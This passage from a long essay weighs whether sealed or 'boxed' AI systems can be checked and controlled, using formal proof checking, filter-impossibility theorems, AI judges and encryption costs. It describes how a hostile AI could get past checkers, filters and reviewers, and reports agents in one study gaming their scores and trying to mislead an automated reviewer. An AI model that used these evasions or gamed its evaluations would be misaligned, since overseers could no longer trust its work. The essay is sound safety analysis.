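Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which every definition and every step of an argument is computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. Other parts of Lean help authors write proofs, but nobody has to trust them, because the kernel checks the finished steps. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, notes that once the statement of a theorem is right, all that matters in principle is that a proof exists, not what it contains. This suits containment well, since an operator could learn that a theorem is true from a single bit, without opening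 the file.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November and gave four reasons. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several checkers accepted the proof.

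Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran four checks of his own and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one. A second checker called nanoda, written independently, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on. Lean lets an author assume a statement without proving it, including the Riemann hypothesis itself, so Rubinstein also listed the axioms behind the results. He found only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted that too.

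Checking the proof by computer took far less time than reading it would. In Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the fastest full check took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Christiano's encrypted box would be 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower, so the same check would take at least two days, and perhaps six years or more. Two days would be practical for a theorem this important.

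The two versions prove the same five theorems, but one is more than 200 times as long as the other, and there must be an enormous number of valid proofs of either length. A hostile author can therefore choose among many proofs that would pass the check, which is why Christiano wanted the shortest one.

### The lines people still have to read

A checker can establish that an author has proved a statement, but the reader must judge whether that statement is the one people had in mind. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction.

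Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious Lean version uses the natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the formal statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too weak would be more dangerous, because an AI could prove the weaker claim, the checker would correctly accept the proof, and people would believe they had the real theorem.

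For the Riemann hypothesis, a person has to read about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through clause by clause. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta is zero at −2.

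The exception for 1 is needed because zeta has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns an arbitrary one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain that their first formal statement left out the exception, and that two other mathematicians noticed. The omission did no harm because the assigned value turned out to be about −0.977, but a value of 0 would have made the statement trivially false. Even experts writing one line about one of the best-known problems in mathematics made a mistake, and they were partly lucky that it was harmless.

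Those twenty lines are enough only because Mathlib already defines the zeta function and people have checked that definition. When Xena's post appeared, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem from them. That is reasonable evidence if whoever wrote the definitions is honest, but a hostile author might have chosen them to make the proof easier.

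People can also overestimate what an author has proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to Xena, in about 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with verified code could easily have thought so.

A formal proof also doesn't show that the explanation that comes with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written argument into Lean may change the argument until the checker accepts it. They say this happened with OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the formal proof therefore does not correspond to the written one. This doesn't matter much to people who only want to know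 whether the theorem is true, but those who read the written proof to learn from it are reading an argument that no program has checked.

Mathematicians want to learn from the Riemann proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and the draft still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. One bit is enough to tell mathematicians that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but understanding why takes hundreds of pages of explanation, much of it from AI.

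### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, another proof checker. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. He and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug in Lean's kernel, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

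The 2010 suggestion to put several checkers in a row required their mistakes to be unrelated. Here the mistakes were unrelated, yet a single false proof still passed both checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof system's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura described several such cases. An OpenAI system specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore worth having, although it can't replace a proof that the first one is sound.

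Lean now has checkers that have been proved unable to accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof covers the checker's own code, but not the compiler or the other software it runs on. A second version, con-ron, is written in a different programming language, which reduces the risk of an undetected compiler fault because the same fault is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

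The arrangement is slightly circular. Lean's original kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, and Claude produced both con-leche and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein and Sutherland also ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People who suspected Claude of being hostile would not want to rely on it in these ways. But other people repeated the checks, and programmers unconnected with the proof had written some of the checkers, so the result does not depend on Claude's honesty. A laboratory that kept its AI secret would find it harder to get so many independent checks.

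Checking a proof can itself be risky, because a Lean file is a program and compiling it runs its author's code. When Anthropic asked the writer of Xena's post to examine an earlier proof of 13 million lines, he put it in a sandbox, a restricted environment, in case it damaged his files. For the Riemann proof, the community exported only the logical steps to a file that could not run anything, and checked those. The sealed box needs the same precaution, because a checker that runs its input gives the AI another channel.

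All this is strong evidence that people can check a proof without trusting its author, provided they can read the statement being proved. It is not evidence about sealing, because Alpöge worked with Claude directly, not through an encrypted box. An AI that wanted to influence people would have had many chances besides the proof. The evidence about hostile authors is also limited, since Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit faults in Lean unless someone had told it to. The Lean manual nevertheless treats any unreviewed AI-written proof as possibly malicious, which is the right policy for a box.

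### Certifying a whole AI

Christiano's plan to have a sealed AI design a friendly one depends on a checker that can certify an entire mind. Yudkowsky, in the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, thought it very improbable that such a checker would be ready in time to be useful.

The proof techniques Yudkowsky had in mind would start with a fairly simple AI built by people with good intentions, and show that it kept those intentions through a billion changes to itself. Checking a finished mind from an enemy would require much stronger techniques.

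Christiano thought it just as improbable that people could build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He noted that both of them could be right, "and then we are in trouble". He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need only a formal language that could express friendliness. The superintelligence could then find a proof in that language, and a simple program could check it. He admitted that expressing friendliness might be as hard as the original problem.

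The work in Lean supports Christiano's view about finding proofs. Langley recalls that the engineers behind seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for each line of code. AI now does much of that kind of work. But the work in Lean also makes stating correctly what to prove look harder. Experts nearly misstated the Riemann hypothesis, even though the statement took a single line and used concepts that mathematicians had agreed on for more than a century. There is no comparable definition of a friendly mind to start from.

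Another reader suggested a way around this. Any theory of how an AI can change itself and stay friendly would also provide a kind of proof that can be checked. The sealed AI would list the changes that lead from a program people already know to be friendly to the new design, and the checker would confirm that each change was of a permitted kind, regardless of who had found it. This answers Yudkowsky's point about techniques well, because it uses the ones he expected to have. However, people would first need a program they knew to be friendly, which is most of what they hoped to get from the box. The sealed AI could make a friendly AI more capable, but could not provide the first one.

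A more modest suggestion was to give the AI only the parts of the problem that have a secure proof procedure. For example, researchers could ask whether a mathematical property survives a particular kind of change, then work out for themselves what the answer meant for safety. Someone else proposed asking for a textbook on friendliness, so that people would understand the solution and build the AI themselves. Christiano would have been very afraid of that, because a book that could take control of one reader's mind could also make that reader write an equally harmful book for the next. Passing the ideas through several generations of researchers would therefore not make them safe.

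### Filters

A proof checker rejects anything that comes without a proof, whereas most safety filters on today's AI systems pass everything they don't recognise as harmful. Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (ICLR 2026) that in some cases no efficient filter outside the model can recognise what is harmful.

One theorem is about filtering the prompts that go into a language model, and another is about filtering its answers. Both assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can prepare quickly but nobody can read without first doing a set amount of computation.

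| Condition | Filtering prompts | Filtering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the filter | Much less than the model's | Possibly more than the model's, but still limited |
| What the filter can use | The prompt, and what its developers learned by querying the model | The prompt and the answer |
| What the filter cannot use | The model's internal workings | The true measure of harm, which may take far more computation than the filter has |
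| What the proof may choose | The model and the source of harmful prompts | The model and the measure of harm |

The first theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, which the filter must usually let through. For any such source, there is a model, and a second source of prompts that make this model do harm, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The second theorem applies to any model and any prompt. There is always another model of similar speed, and a measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers to that prompt.

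The last row of the table limits the conclusions that can be drawn. The theorems show that unfilterable models can exist, not that any model in use is one. The second theorem also uses a measure of harm constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues agree that a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the result is about answers whose effects are very hard to work out. They justify assuming the worst case by arguing that an outside filter has to work whatever is inside the model. This is a fair assumption for containment, where the AI might be hostile and nobody understands its internal workings.

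They conclude that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability, and that auditors need access to a model's internal workings. The theorems don't quite establish the first conclusion. The theorem about prompts shows only that a much weaker filter can fail, while the one about answers shows that even a stronger filter can fail. A third theorem, about filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, also requires the assumption that a hidden watermark can survive whatever edits the filter makes.

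None of this rules out a gatekeeper that blocks every action it can't prove safe, because such a gatekeeper does not have to recognise harm. It also does not affect a box that can return only one possible answer to each question, since the AI then has no harmless-looking alternatives to choose from. However, some recent time-lock puzzles rely on lattice problems, as does most homomorphic encryption, which the encrypted box uses to seal in the AI. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers hope, that supports the seal but also the existence of answers that no filter can judge.

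Ball and colleagues also tested two filters that companies have released, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 prompts designed to get harmful answers. The answers came from models that other developers had altered to comply with such requests. Llama Guard missed 34% of the prompts and then 59% to 67% of the answers to those prompts, so 20% to 23% of the attempts got through both stages. With ShieldGemma, 66% to 71% got through. Disguising the prompts usually made the filters miss more of them. Both filters are small and old by late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current filters. They also measure ordinary weakness, not the effect in the theorems, which no amount of training would remove.

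### Answers with no formal test

A sealed AI might be most useful for advice about what research to do next. Such advice comes with no proof to check and no clear list of harms to filter out, so someone has to judge it. Recent studies compare expert judges with AI judges, mostly on research ideas written by AI.

In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from twelve fields without knowing which system had produced each one. The correlation between experts was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.59. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports almost the same result for 50 research proposals, with a correlation of 0.56 between two experts and 0.51 to 0.59 for the three best AI judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), an AI judge picked the same report as the majority of five experts in 8 of 10 pairs. With so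 few pairs, the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%.

These are rates of agreement, and the error rate could be much higher or lower. Suppose each expert's score were the true quality of an idea plus an independent error. A correlation of 0.57 between two experts would then mean that each one's scores had a correlation of about 0.75 with true quality, and the average of nine experts about 0.96. A laboratory could then get reliable judgements by asking more people. But if the experts all overlooked the same kind of flaw, they would agree closely and still be wrong. We can't tell from the studies which is the case, because nobody carried out all the plans to see which ones worked.

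In *InsightPro*, soundness was the dimension that matters most for safety and also the hardest to judge. Both the experts and the AI judges agreed least about it, and it was the only one of six dimensions on which GPT-6 Astra did not match the experts' agreement with each other.

AI judges also tend to be too lenient. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares AI judges with 25,139 ratings by experts. The experts rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI judges found almost everything acceptable. The AI judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 6.67 to 4.36 for one model, which the experts' ratings did not support. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better.

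*LitReview Arena* (2026) found a more extreme case in reviews of scientific literature. Experts ranked the human-written reviews first, but an AI judge gave them an Elo rating of 310, against 2,490 for GPT-5.2. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players, a gap that large means the lower-rated side almost never wins. The judge apparently mistook fluent, AI-like writing for quality. A laboratory that used one AI to judge another's advice could therefore be worst at rejecting bad plans from the AI it was trying to check.

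A hostile author would make all these figures worse because it could choose which plan to submit. If a judge missed one in five serious flaws, an author with twenty flawed plans could expect about four to pass, and it would need only one. It would also look for plans that were convincing despite their flaws, which was the problem with BoMAI's answers to its operator. People can test some plans by carrying out a small part first, but this helps only if the flaw shows up early and does little damage.

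## Would the sealed problem-solvers return a good answer?

In a reverse box, the people who choose the AI's goal mean well, but they could still return a terrible one, even if the seal were perfect and the outer AI had no influence on them. A powerful AI may then act on that goal before anyone else has reviewed it.

### A century alone with a problem

Christiano announced his 2012 goal on LessWrong in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, and several readers worried about the person inside. One compared the arrangement to kidnapping someone and confining them to a box for the rest of their life to work on a single moral question. After ten years the prisoner might be resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. An emulation of the same brain would feel the same way. Designers couldn't simply cut boredom out of a brain, and any entertainment they supplied might distract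 the prisoner or change the prisoner's values.

Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would probably start by making a very pleasant place to work and a community to share it. He did expect their values to change in other ways. For example, they would soon realise that no real person has unlimited computing power, so their own situation must be hypothetical, and they might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

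The same reader thought the power to create anything was itself dangerous. Someone might begin by creating an attractive companion and then put the problem off forever. Early choices would also affect later ones, so small differences at the start might lead to very different goals. Another reader doubted that one person could create colleagues, organise them and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own. Designers could make this easier by starting with an established research community. But no community has ever lived for centuries with the power to make whatever it wants, so nobody knows how its values would change.

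Armstrong had a more general objection to indirect normativity, a term that Christiano took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People can already describe ways the sealed process might fail, and precautions that would probably, but not certainly, prevent those failures. So the result of the process can't define what people value, because if it did, nobody could meaningfully say that the process had gone wrong.

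One reply was that the people inside can study the same risks. They could isolate part of their group, let it try something new and watch what happened before anyone else tried it. Any foreseeable failure would then be unlikely. Armstrong answered that he had thought of some of these problems himself, but didn't trust other people to think of them before they had changed. Sending in many different people would bring in more ideas, but would also give the group more ways to go wrong socially. He concluded that people should settle questions about values before sealing anyone in, and leave the technical problems to those inside.

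Studying a risk from inside should work well against sudden failures, such as a drug that makes people irrational. It is much weaker against gradual changes in judgement, because the people who would have to notice the change have changed themselves. Unlike ordinary people, emulations could save copies of themselves on the first day and restart them centuries later to review the conclusions reached since, though the copies might not understand the reasoning.

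### Which version of a person should decide?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up this difficulty in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of them would value. He imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The machines compute something he can't explain to Carlsmith. He says it is a little like happiness, but he doesn't think it is conscious. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe says this would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

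Galaxy Joe may have found something precious, or he may have gone wrong somewhere. Carlsmith can't check galaxy Joe's conclusion against the truth about value, because on the view he is examining there is no truth apart from what the idealised person would think. A more ordinary example of his is a novel that contains no errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether an ideal process of reflection would include reading it. The altruist would be glad afterwards to have read it, but a brainwashed person would say the same.

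One possible test is to distrust any influence that could have persuaded someone of anything. Carlsmith points out that people's attachment to their home town would fail this test, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The test would also miss a harmful idea that persuades people because of its content. He concludes that no idealising procedure has special authority, and that people have to choose which procedures to trust.

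The designers of a sealed program would have to make that choice before anyone goes in. Even the surroundings they choose would have an influence, as *New Metaethical AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* points out. Adding a final veto doesn't avoid the choice. *The proposal to add a Last Judge to an AI* considers giving an idealised person an off switch. It notes that the switch goes to whatever mind the chosen procedure implies. So if the procedure produces galaxy Joe, he also controls the switch.

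How much this matters depends on what the designers want from the process. Different versions of it would probably produce different complete rankings of possible futures, but many might arrive at a modest goal, such as preventing extinction and leaving later decisions to the people alive then. Designers could define the process several times, with different people and surroundings, and use only the conclusions that all the versions share. Agreement would be good evidence that the starting conditions hadn't determined the answer, although every version could still make the same mistake.

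Christiano himself later moved towards relying on people in more familiar circumstances. He outlined a goal based on what people would want for futures they might really live in, with an AI protecting them. One of his lesser reasons was that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions.

### Choosing among too many worlds

With enough computing power, the people inside might try to choose the best future by examining simulated ones. Armstrong warned against this in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He imagined an evil AI that designs future worlds for people to inspect. It is constrained to faithfully create whichever world they approve, so it can do harm only through the worlds it chooses to show them. It would design a "siren world", which seems irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible suffering. A whole world is far too complicated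 to inspect fully, so the AI would have many places to hide the suffering.

The argument works without the evil AI, because a search through every possible world will find siren worlds if they are possible. Good worlds may be more common, since they don't need anything to conceal suffering. But the search returns the world with the highest score rather than a typical good one, and Armstrong expects that to be a "marketing world", where everything serves to impress the inspector. For example, puppets controlled to look happy could score higher on any test of happiness than happy people who do as they like, because the people spend their time on things other than showing they are happy.

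One reader objected that nobody could simulate whole universes to search through. Armstrong replied that Christiano's proposal allowed for such a search, and that people might have a similar problem if they approved an AI's plans after a brief look at the predicted results.

Armstrong's remedy is to search less. People could accept the first world that is good enough, or compare only the results of a limited number of realistic decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2^25 worlds, or about 33 million. Suppose, for illustration, that one world in a million is good and one in a trillion is a marketing world. A search of 33 million worlds would include about 33 good ones and have only about a one-in-30,000 chance of including any marketing world. A search of ten trillion would include about ten marketing worlds, and one of them would probably get the highest score. He adds that the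 limited search is safe only if none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that is trying to impress the inspectors.

The people inside could adopt such limits before they start, so this failure is easier to avoid than gradual changes in their values. But they would also have to apply the same limits to the goal they send out. If they return a rule for scoring worlds, the outer AI will look for the highest-scoring future it can reach, carrying out the search they had avoided. A goal that the AI can fully achieve, like the safety limits in a gatekeeper's specification, would give it less reason to search that way.

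### An AI built inside the seal

The seal does not protect against an AI that the people inside build themselves. They would be tempted to build one, because it might solve in a day a problem that would take them a thousand years. If it deceived them, it could choose the goal they return, and the outer AI would pursue that goal in the real world.

One reader of Christiano's post worried that even the unlimited computer might be dangerous, because it might alter its users to make something easier to explain. Christiano replied that he meant only a machine that runs the programs people give it, such as a version of Python with unlimited memory. The danger would then come from the programs they choose, some of which might look harmless. For example, a search for short programs that predict a set of data could find programs containing inhabitants with plans of their own.

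The people inside could also fail to return a goal because of a simple accident, since a program that never finished could hang the computer. Designers could stop any program that ran for more than a million years, but Christiano ultimately wanted people to be able to run calculations of any length, which no fixed limit allows.

Unlike developers in the real world, the people inside face no competitor about to launch a dangerous AI, so they can wait until they have proved a program safe, as Leake suggested for QACI, or decide never to build an AI at all. This is one of the best arguments for a reverse box, but it depends on everyone with access to the computer staying patient for as long as the work lasts. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought designers should therefore concentrate on safeguards that keep the research community working well, since nobody outside knows enough to plan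 the research itself.

### What the designers owe the people inside

If an emulation feels as its original did, making it work for centuries may be forced labour. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a proposal for learning to imitate people, suggests that an emulation in this position might turn against its original and try to break out. It also predicts that a typical emulation living comfortably and securely would care at least a little about its original, so decent treatment would also make the design safer. But it predicts that an emulation's aims will drift unless the emulation keeps studying its original, which it couldn't do in a sealed program that takes no input.

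Whether there is anyone to mistreat depends on the design. Leake's AI would run the program, so the inhabitants would experience whatever happened in it, but Christiano's AI only has to predict what the program would return. A rough prediction might not create anyone, though a detailed enough one might be no different from running the program.

Moral concern could also limit what the people inside are willing to do. They might want to simulate the history of the Earth to find colleagues, but this would recreate all its suffering, and one reader thought no moral person would do it.

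The interests of people inside and outside could also conflict. If the AI gave everyone equal weight, simulated people might outnumber biological ones and receive most of its resources. The reader who raised this disliked the result, but also disliked counting people for less because they live in a machine. Another reader pointed out that the people inside might decide that selfishness is right and make the outer AI serve them instead of its builders. Designers could ask volunteers for consent before copying them, but it isn't clear that someone can consent on behalf of a copy who will have to live with the decision.

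### Who could go inside?

Nobody can yet emulate a person, so any near-term attempt would need a substitute. The uploading proposal would train an AI from scratch to predict one person's actions from recordings of their brain activity. The recordings would be recent at first, then older and older, so that the AI had to learn how the person makes choices instead of reading off a choice they had already made. The training environment would have to be carefully constructed so that the AI never needed to model the world beyond the person.

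*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives a simple argument for imitation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.

The usual objection is that predicting someone can be harder than being them, because a predictor has to estimate how likely every possible action is, while an actor only has to give one convincing performance. Training might therefore produce a hidden planner, as it might in Bengio's Predictor, and here the planner could be more intelligent than the person being predicted. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would only have seen its choices affect a calculation. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have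 no reason to seek power in the world. That is plausible for a system that only predicts. Even so, in the uploading proposal, imitation by very large neural networks is not expected to be safe by default.

A perfect imitation would still have human weaknesses. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* noted that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them wouldn't be either. Spending centuries in a sealed program would be one such circumstance. An AI trained only to imitate people also doesn't go on learning for years, as they do. If its developers let it continue learning by other means, it might manage long research projects, but Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer cover it.

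In Christiano's HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a person answers a question in a short time by passing smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. If each person asks ten questions, two levels of helpers involve 111 people in all, and five levels involve 111,111. Nobody works for long enough to go mad or change their values much. Developers could also collect real examples of short judgements and train an AI to imitate them.

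Some problems can't be divided up like this, because some ideas come only to people who have studied a subject for years. Errors can also spread upwards, much as they could along QACI's chain of imagined days. Asking several copies the same question would catch accidental mistakes, but copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes.

Language models offer a quicker substitute, because they already predict what people write. A developer could give one the beginning of an excellent paper on AI alignment and ask it to predict the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, describes this approach as the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from such models. They think prediction is the easiest objective to train into a model without the model acquiring some other aim, because prediction is simple.

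The main danger is that the model may predict text written by another AI. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI wrote any given research paper. If 1% of human papers and 10% of the hostile AI's are good, a good paper has only about a 1% chance of coming from the hostile AI. Now suppose the developer asks for a complete solution to alignment, and the model's estimate is that one in a million human papers and one in a hundred of the AI's contain a solution or something that looks like one. The chance that the AI is the author rises to about 91%. The model would then write what a hostile AI would write, even though it had no hostile aims itself.

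These figures are invented, but Hubinger and colleagues make the same general point that asking for more increases this risk, because it means asking for something less likely. They suggest wording requests so that a human author is much more likely, though this has become harder as AI writes more research. Asking for a useful next step is safer than asking for a finished solution, but it gives up much of what a sealed community with centuries to think was supposed to provide.

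### Researchers with a score to aim at

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives some evidence of how well artificial problem-solvers do alignment research. It reports on AI agents that tried to correct ten faults in smaller language models, including deception, made-up claims and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

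Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. It combined three to five tests, and if a method brought no improvement on one of them, it scored zero overall. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

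The best methods closed part of the gap for every fault, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. For all ten faults, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of those the agents had worked on.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also found that agents did no better when starting from a human idea.

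Chen and colleagues didn't seal the agents in, but when they removed internet access in the work on sycophancy, they detected no loss. Removing the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each result comes from a single run, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that isolated researchers would need a good library more than a connection to the outside world.

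Problem-solvers in the study also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky result, and in some it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Honest work could go wrong in a similar way, since agents that improved a model on only one test didn't find methods that worked more generally. Armstrong's marketing worlds are an extreme case of the same problem.

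All of this depended on people choosing the faults and tests beforehand. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Nobody has a test for a fault they haven't discovered. The agents also had about 150 scored attempts at each fault, and faults that appear only after days of work would allow far fewer. No test exists for whether a powerful AI should pursue a given goal, and the people in a sealed program would return one goal without ever seeing a score.

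## Would anyone pay for the seal and keep it closed?

A sealed design is useful only if somebody builds the boundary and keeps it shut. Building it with encryption makes computing far more expensive. Even a cheap boundary stops an AI from doing some things its owners want, so they have a reason to open it, and any rival without one has an advantage.

### What encryption adds to the bill

When Christiano proposed his encrypted box in 2010, one reader estimated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory would run at least 500 million times slower inside it. The encryption has to hide which memory location the program is using, so the computer has to process every location at every step. Christiano agreed that an ordinary program would be extremely slow, but thought that one made up of many parallel operations would do much better. He expected cryptographers to eventually find a more compact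 form of homomorphic encryption, and guessed that an AI might then run about 10 times slower on 20 times as many processors.

That is 200 times as much computing. A later estimate puts the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. If the price depends only on processor time, a computation that normally costs $1 million would cost far more under encryption:

| Assumption | Computing needed, compared with no encryption | Cost |
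|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs in both encryption methods and chips | 10 to 100 times | $10 million to $100 million |
| Christiano's guess | 200 times | $200 million |
| The later estimate | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times | $1 billion to $1 trillion |

Delay could be as big an obstacle as price. If Christiano's guess were right, a computation that normally takes a day would take ten. On the same hardware, it would take nearly three years with 1,000 times the work, and about 2,700 years with a million times. Extra processors help only if the work can be divided among them.

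Encryption slows some tasks far more than others. In one comparison, an encrypted neural network took 1.8 seconds to recognise a handwritten digit, while a laptop running without encryption took about 0.9 milliseconds, roughly 2,000 times faster. The ratio is approximate because the two runs used different machines. Multiplying a single pair of encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds instead of a few nanoseconds, which is more than a billion times slower. Some schemes reduce the overhead per number by packing many numbers into one encrypted block and processing them together. Both figures are for tiny computations, whereas a large language model has billions of internal values and many layers.

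Today's AI suits encryption better than the reader's 500-megabyte program. A neural network's connections are fixed, so the numbers to combine at each step are set in advance, and the computer doesn't have to process the whole memory every time. But each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and too much noise makes them impossible to decrypt. The computer therefore has to refresh them, which is slow, and a network with many layers needs many refreshes. Special chips could speed this up, but they can't remove the extra data and operations that encryption requires.

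Christiano thought homomorphic encryption was far more powerful than containing an AI required. He believed nobody had looked for a more efficient method because cryptographers didn't worry about hostile AI, and the people who did had little faith in containment.

The cost also depends on how much of the AI's development and use is encrypted. If developers encrypt only the finished AI, they pay the overhead each time they ask it a question. If they distrust the AI during training, they have to encrypt the training as well. An overhead of 1,000 times would raise the cost of training a $100 million model to $100 billion. A government might pay $1 billion for the answer to one very important question, but it is hard to imagine anyone paying $100 billion while a rival trains a similar model for a thousandth of the price.

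Most forms of containment need no encryption. A computer costs about as much to run without an internet connection as with one, and Cohen and colleagues thought a large company could afford their sealed room. Building a secure site might still take more than a year, which is a long time in this industry. After that, the main loss is the work the AI can't do from inside.

### Falling behind a connected rival

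Suppose two companies use equally capable AIs to improve a piece of software. One AI is connected, so it can look things up, change the code and test the result itself, and it completes 200 rounds of changes overnight. The other is sealed and can only give suggestions to an engineer. If the engineer needs 15 minutes to check and try each suggestion, 200 rounds take 50 hours, more than a normal working week. The second company has more control over what its AI does, but it will probably release its product later.

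Developers build AI mainly to sell it or use it widely, and their investors expect a return. A developer that seals its model earns less from it and learns less from users. Developers might all prefer that everyone seal their most dangerous models, but each would lose by doing it alone.

Supporters of containment can reply that some tasks need only an occasional answer, which people can check. If a bank wants a proof that its software has no flaw of a certain kind, one answer a month may be enough, and the AI doesn't need the internet to write the proof. A developer could keep its most capable AI sealed for such work and use weaker, connected agents for everything else.

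This is a good reply as long as the weaker agents are competitive. It doesn't make the seal profitable, though, because a rival could get the same proof from an unsealed AI more cheaply. A developer would choose the seal only if it thought the unsealed AI was dangerous, or if a customer or government required it.

Developers do sometimes accept delays for safety. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring and paused most new features. In April it also stopped making changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt them. After the incidents described below, it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These measures were a substantial burden but a temporary one, and most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Keeping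 an AI sealed would be a burden for as long as anyone used it.

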